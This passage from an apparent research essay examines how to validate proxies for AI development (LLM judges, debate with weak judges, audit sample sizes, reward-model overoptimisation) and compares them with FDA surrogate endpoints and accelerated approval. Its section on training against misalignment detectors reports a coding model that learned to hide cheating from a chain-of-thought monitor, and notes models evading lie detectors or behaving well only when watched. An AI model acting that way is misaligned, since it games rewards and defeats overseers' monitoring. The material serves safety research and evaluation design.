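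The process score was most useful where the visible result was least informative. Among the 722 tests that failed on the faulty code, 42% of those with above-median process scores were good, compared with 17% of the rest. However, the evidence is narrow because 91% of the good tests came from two projects. The judges were also small by current standards, and a larger one might add more information.

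The judge's apparent skill also depended on the information it was given. When the researchers gave the 32-billion-parameter judge the visible result, its AUC rose from 0.728 to 0.831, because it could simply repeat that result. Giving it the real fix made no clear difference. Anyone validating a process score should therefore hide the visible result from the judge.

Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, describe a similar problem, in which a score and the label used to check it depend on the same few words. They used the first 50 characters of each reply to score whether two models differ in refusing a request. The score matched a keyword label from the same characters almost perfectly (AUC 0.985) but matched judgements of the full replies much less well (0.592). One model often opened with a stock phrase that contained no refusal keyword and refused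 later. The judgements of refusal were debatable, but the problem also appeared in a more controlled test with factual questions. With 50 characters, the score's AUC was 0.184 higher against the proxy label than against correctness, and this difference fell to at most 0.045 with 120 characters or more.

Incremental validity still concerns only individual cases. The study of bug tests shows that a large judge can help identify good attempts, but it doesn't show that training an agent to earn higher process scores would make it write better tests.

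### Weak models in place of human overseers

Debate is one proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides which is right. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer, which may be wrong. The judge is often meant to be a person, but experiments with people are slow, so many researchers use a weaker language model instead. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used such a model and acknowledges that it may not reproduce human judgement.

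*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming and logic problems, where the judge's verdicts could be checked against the correct answers. Adding a critic raised the judge's F1 score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and had no clear effect in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of summarising it. A single critique brought almost all the benefit. The experiment had no human judges, so it does not show whether people would check a critic's claims as often.

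*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models as judges of claims about COVID-19. After a debate, people were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o 69.8%, but they gave the same verdict on only 67.9% of cases. Two judges with those accuracies and unrelated mistakes would agree on 58%. After consultancy, people and GPT-4o agreed on 52.2%, no better than a coin toss. Every kind of judge was more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but the gain was 10 points for people and 19 for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o was also the debater, so only the small model was a weaker judge than the debater.

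*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, in which 507 people and several models judged arguments about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 gained 5.6 points, Claude Sonnet 4 lost 6.3 (not quite statistically significant) and the small Gemma-3-4B lost 25. A researcher who used one of these models in place of people could have concluded that debate either improves or reduces accuracy, depending on the model.

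The models and the people did not start from the same place, however. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before the debate, which left it less to learn. The researchers therefore also told half of the model judges to hold a false belief about the topic, which brought average accuracy down to about 50%. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 this way under several protocols that they had also tried on people. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

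| Protocol | People | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| Debate, then a related question | +7.9 | −0.8 |
| Debate, then group discussion | +10.2 | −1.1 |
| Debate | +16.3 | −1.5 |
| Debate, then majority vote | +19.4 | +3.3 |
| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | +19.4 | +2.8 |

Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefits of debate may not carry over to weak AI judges. But the protocols rank in much the same order for the model as for people, with a correlation of about 0.84 between the two columns. On the fitted line, a protocol that leaves the model's accuracy unchanged improves people's by about 12 points. If this pattern held up, researchers could use the model to choose which protocols to test on people, but not to decide whether a protocol works.

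Six protocols are too few to establish the pattern. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.98, none of the model's changes is statistically significant, and the human voting results reuse verdicts from the debate and discussion experiments. A proper test would need a dozen or more protocols, each judged by the model and by a separate group of people.

The people in these experiments are also stand-ins for the overseers of a very capable system. They were online recruits who read short arguments, while those overseers would presumably have training, tools and more time, and would face more persuasive arguments.

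## Keeping a proxy valid once decisions and training depend on it

A team validates a proxy while it is still measuring the outcome of every change, but stops measuring every outcome once it trusts the proxy. In the customer-support example, the team runs real experiments only on changes with middling scores. It releases changes with large score gains based on the score alone, so it no longer sees how those changes affect customers.

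### Drift that ordinary monitoring misses

If large gains in the score stop helping customers, perhaps because the engineers have learned which phrases the judge scores highly, the experiments on changes with middling gains can look the same as before. Schultzberg proves that their results are compatible with any error rate among the released changes, from 0% to 100%.

He also simulated a team that considered 150 changes per period. From the seventh period on, once a change's true gain in the score passed two points, each further point made its expected effect on customers 0.08 points worse. The team still released about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them failed to help, although its rule was supposed to keep that share to at most 10%. A statistical alarm that monitored only the ordinary experiments detected the problem in 1.7% of simulated runs. When the team also ran experiments on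 a random 40% of its releases, the same kind of alarm went off in 96% of runs, with a median delay of three and a half periods.

Using the extra experiments only to update the thresholds reduced bad releases after the break from 59 to 31 per run, while the alarm, which sent all later changes back to real experiments, reduced them to 23. No threshold could have solved the problem, because after the break even a change with the most favourable score had a 21% chance of not helping.

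### How many audits a team needs

These extra experiments are the audits mentioned earlier. An audit need not delay a release, because the team can keep a small random group of users on the old version for comparison.

Suppose that each audit reveals whether the decision was wrong, and that the team wants to notice if its error rate rises from p₀ to p₁. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the normal approximation gives

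number of audits = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

For a rise from 5% to 15%, this is 43.4, so the team needs 44 audits. It would raise the alarm if five or more of the 44 decisions were wrong. By an exact calculation, that rule has an 81% chance of detecting the rise and a 6.7% chance of a false alarm, which is slightly more than intended. Detecting a rise to only 10% takes about 150 audits.

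The pharmacists for the medicines app described earlier planned to review a random tenth of the edits that the judge would have released. At two edits a week, they would do at most ten audits a year and need more than four years to reach 44. Auditing 40% of the edits would get them there in about a year but, at 33 hours per edit, would take roughly 1,450 hours of work. A small team should therefore choose its audit rate based on how long it can tolerate an undetected problem.

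Most audits also give only a noisy estimate. In the customer-support example, an experiment measures the effect on customers with a standard error of 0.3 points, so about 16% of audited releases would appear to do harm even if the rule were working and only 5% really failed to help. The average effect across audits is a better check. Released changes should improve the resolution rate by 0.38 points on average, and about 25 audits would have an 80% chance of detecting that this benefit had halved.

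Checking the results after every audit raises the risk of a false alarm, so a team that does this needs a sequential test, which accounts for repeated checks. The team should also stop immediately after a single very serious failure, whatever the count.

### Picking the highest score

Drift can have outside causes, such as users changing their habits, but relying on a proxy can also cause it. This second effect is Goodhart's law, and it works differently when a team uses proxy scores to pick the best of many candidates than when it trains a model on those scores.

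The mildest version needs no cheating. Suppose that a judge's score for an answer is the answer's quality plus an unrelated error, and that both follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Then

expected quality above average = (score above average) × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

The variances are equal, so the fraction is one half. If a system writes 100 answers and the judge picks the one it scores highest (best-of-n sampling), the winner's score will typically be about 3.5 standard deviations of quality above average, but its quality will be only about 1.8 above, with the rest due to luck. The winner is still much better than a typical answer, and under these assumptions sampling more answers never makes the result worse.

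Teams do the same thing with changes to a system. Suppose a change really raises the support judge's score by one point, and the measured gain has a standard error of one point. The measured gain then has a 2.6% chance of exceeding the release threshold of 2.94 points. If the team tries 20 equivalent versions, there is a 41% chance that at least one will pass. Scoring the winner again on fresh replies removes most of this luck and costs very little.

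Searching through more answers can do serious harm if the judge scoring them has a flaw. Suppose one answer in a thousand exploits the flaw and gets top marks despite being useless. Choosing the best of ten answers then selects a useless one about 1% of the time. With 1,000 answers, this rises to 63%, and with 5,000, to more than 99%. A check on a few hundred ordinary answers would probably have shown the judge to be accurate.

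Drug companies face this kind of selection too. A company that screens thousands of compounds for their effect on cholesterol will pick those that change it most, including some that don't protect the heart. But the compounds stay the same no matter how often a laboratory measures them.

### Training on the score

Training a language model on a judge's score changes the model itself, which has no counterpart in medicine. Best-of-n can only choose among answers the model already gives, and it has to draw thousands to find a rare exploit. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, so an exploit that began as one answer in a thousand can become the model's usual response. It can also produce exploits that were absent from the answers used to validate the judge.

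Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality rises and then falls under both methods. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised language models against the smaller models' scores. These scores were the proxy, and the large model's score was the reference outcome.

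They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. With d for its square root, the reference score changed by

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

Here a reflects how fast quality rises at first, and b reflects how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. With invented values of a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, quality under best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers, with a gain of 0.8. By d = 4, the best of about 24 million, the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

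The proxy score kept rising after quality had peaked. Mild random error cannot explain that, so optimisation must have exploited flaws in the small reward models. Larger reward models and more training data helped. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point did not improve quality at a given distance and only had the same effect as stopping earlier, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

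That study did not find a clear rule for how much data a reward model needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for a simplified model in which the quality of answers is normally distributed:

largest possible gain = σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the spread in quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons used for training, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot bring more gain and may do harm. More data raises the limit very slowly. Even with p = 1, going from 1,000 to a million comparisons raises it only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ.

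Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reference grader and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve based on the square root of log M explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation in the best quality reached, depending on the set-up. A plain logarithm fitted the results for the smallest proxy about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. The experiment selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written and did not train any language models against the proxies, so it could not show whether training would produce new ways of exploiting them.

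Training a model to score well with a judge can make it much worse, as happened to one of the story-writing models in the previous section. The proxy does not show when the reference outcome peaks, so a developer has to measure that outcome at several points during training and be willing to go back to an earlier version. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the final system with human judgements that were not used in training.

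### Whether to train on alignment proxies or hold them back

Human judgements are too slow for some purposes, and people may not recognise a hidden goal. Developers therefore want automatic tests for misalignment, but they disagree about whether to use them in training.

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, MacDermott (2025) argues for keeping such detectors out of training. Suppose only one in ten of a developer's training ideas produces an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a misaligned model that fails would need only a tiny change to pass. If the developer rewards models for passing during training, training will probably make that change. A model that passes would then still have only about a 10% chance of being aligned.

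If the developer instead saves the test for the end, and starts again with another idea whenever a model fails, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Each attempt has a 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% chance of producing an aligned model that passes, and a 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% chance of producing a misaligned model that passes. The developer would need five or six training runs on average to get one that passes.

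The calculation assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently. A commenter objected that alignment may be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. If the first model then fails the test and the second passes, the two results cancel, and the chance that the second is aligned returns to 10%. MacDermott accepts that the method helps only if some ideas work and others do not. With a base rate of 1% and a test that aligned models pass only twice as often as misaligned ones, the method raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to 2%.

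Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, argues that training always rewards some proxy for good behaviour, so whether a particular proxy is safe to use should be tested by experiment. A model's internal activity might reveal things that are hard to judge from its answers, such as whether it behaved well only because it thought someone was watching. Training also tends to find the easiest way to improve the score, so even an imperfect test may improve the model's behaviour if behaving well is easier than fooling the test.

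The strongest reason for training on a test is that it may raise the share of models that are aligned, even if it ruins the test. In MacDermott's example, if training raised that share from 10% to 60%, the developer would be better off with a useless test and a 60% chance of an aligned model than with a good test and a 50% chance. But the developer would need some other measurement to know that the share had risen.

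Experiments on training against monitors have given mixed results. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a coding model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), and the model learned to cheat without revealing it there. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also lists work by the research group FAR, which found that training against a lie detector can lead to either honesty or evasion.

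A developer can train on some proxies and reserve others, and should choose which before training starts. The reserved proxies need different weaknesses from those used in training. Nanda is less worried about training against a fixed probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, because researchers can probably train a new probe afterwards. He worries more about retraining the probe every 100 steps, since the model may end up with activity that no probe can read. Researchers could test how far such damage spreads by training models with planted behaviours against one detection tool and measuring how much worse the other tools become.

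Reserved tests also become less informative with repeated use. A developer that changes its training method each time a model fails the final test is selecting on that test, though less strongly than if it trained on it. The developer should count those attempts and keep at least one measurement unused until the last decision.

### When to validate again

Even a reserved proxy has a record only for the kinds of models and changes on which the developer tested it. These events should trigger a new check:

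| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| A new base model | Repeat some past interventions on the new model, measuring both proxy and outcome |
| Training on the proxy or a close relative | Stop counting the proxy as evidence about that model |
| A new judge, or new instructions for it | Have people label outputs from both arms again |
| New users, languages or tools | Reweight the old data if they cover the new cases, or else label new ones |
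| A score outside the range in the log | Run the costly experiment |
| An audit alarm, or an incident the proxy should have caught | Return to costly experiments for that class of changes |

Reweighting existing data costs much less than collecting new data. Liu and colleagues use it to estimate how well a surrogate would work in a new group of patients, even if researchers know only those patients' baseline characteristics. The method assumes that treatment affects similar patients in the same way in both groups. A developer could use reweighting to adjust for a larger share of Spanish speakers, but not for a new model whose Spanish answers fool the judge more often.

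A developer usually can't run another hundred experiments for each new model. It could instead repeat 20 past changes, including some with large effects on the proxy in each direction, and check whether the outcomes fall inside the 95% prediction intervals from the old data. If the old relationship still holds, the chance that four or more outcomes fall outside is only about 1.6%. If the intervals now contain only 75% of outcomes, that chance is 77%. The check is likely to detect a breakdown that large but could easily miss a smaller one.

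Old proxies tend to remain in use unless a set event or date triggers a review. The Institute for Progress complains that US drug regulation examines new surrogates very strictly but rarely audits old ones, which stay in use because of precedent. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that FDA's advisers review the accepted surrogates every year, and that Congress give FDA explicit authority to retire those without clear evidence. An AI developer could schedule similar reviews by giving each validation an expiry date.

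### Accelerated approval

Medicine also has a procedure for acting on a proxy before its validation is complete. In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the FDA created accelerated approval for drugs against serious diseases without good treatments. A company may sell such a drug if the drug improves a marker that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial does not show the benefit.

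Cancer drugs provide the longest record. According to *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, the FDA granted 167 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs between 1992 and 2022, with each use of a drug counted separately. By August 2024, 102 (61%) had become full approvals, 31 (19%) had been withdrawn and 34 (20%) were still awaiting a decision. Of those with a final decision, 23% were withdrawn. The median time was 3.1 years to full approval and 3.8 years to withdrawal.

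*Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* (Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues, 2023) reports 15 withdrawals for lack of benefit among 66 approvals between 2009 and 2022, also 23%.

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports that full approval took a median of 2.2 years when the confirmatory trial showed longer survival and 3.7 years when it did not. Full approval therefore does not always mean that patients live longer. Because the better results came sooner, the approvals still pending may do worse than those already settled.

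Accelerated approval is weakest when nobody enforces the requirement to confirm a benefit to patients. In 2016, the FDA approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, against the advice of its scientific staff, because a small trial showed a slight increase in a muscle protein. It then approved three more drugs based on the same marker. When the Federation of American Scientists described the case, no completed study had confirmed that any of the four drugs benefited patients.

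In 2021, the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it cleared amyloid plaques from the brain, although several large trials had already shown that clearing them did not reliably slow the disease. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, responded by limiting coverage of this class of drugs to patients in approved studies. The manufacturer later took aducanumab off the market.

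Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, companies must report on their progress about every six months, and FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw approval. An early start matters because patients are harder to recruit once they can get the drug without joining the trial.

### What a provisional release would require

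An AI developer that releases a model on proxy evidence could accept similar duties. Suppose the medicines company wants to move its app to a new model because the judge marks half as many of its replies as dangerous. Before the release, the company would publish the outcome it expects, such as a fall in truly dangerous replies from 2% to 1%, and the result that would make it go back to the old model. It would keep a random group of users on the old model and have pharmacists read about 2,300 replies from each model. At two minutes a reply, the reading would take about 150 hours, which the company can fit into a few weeks.

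The deadline has to be short, because a developer may replace a model within months. If each new model arrives before anyone has confirmed the last one, the developer can go for years without checking its proxy. One solution is to forbid a second provisional release on the same proxy until the first has a result, a rule that would have held back the three drugs that followed eteplirsen. Another is to make the permission expire automatically, so that a developer that delays loses it. Large customers could also follow Medicare's example and use a provisional model only where someone is measuring the outcome.

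The developer must also be able to withdraw the model, which means keeping the old one ready to run. A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, so it would need the confirmatory evidence before the release.

Because the patients are seriously ill and have few alternatives, the FDA accepts that some provisional approvals will turn out to be mistakes. These patients take the risk in the hope of benefiting themselves, whereas an AI model may harm people who never chose to use it. If the feared harm is a rare catastrophe, a few weeks of measurement after release will almost certainly find nothing, whether or not the model is safe. Provisional release is therefore suitable only when the feared harms are common enough to measure and mild enough to reverse.
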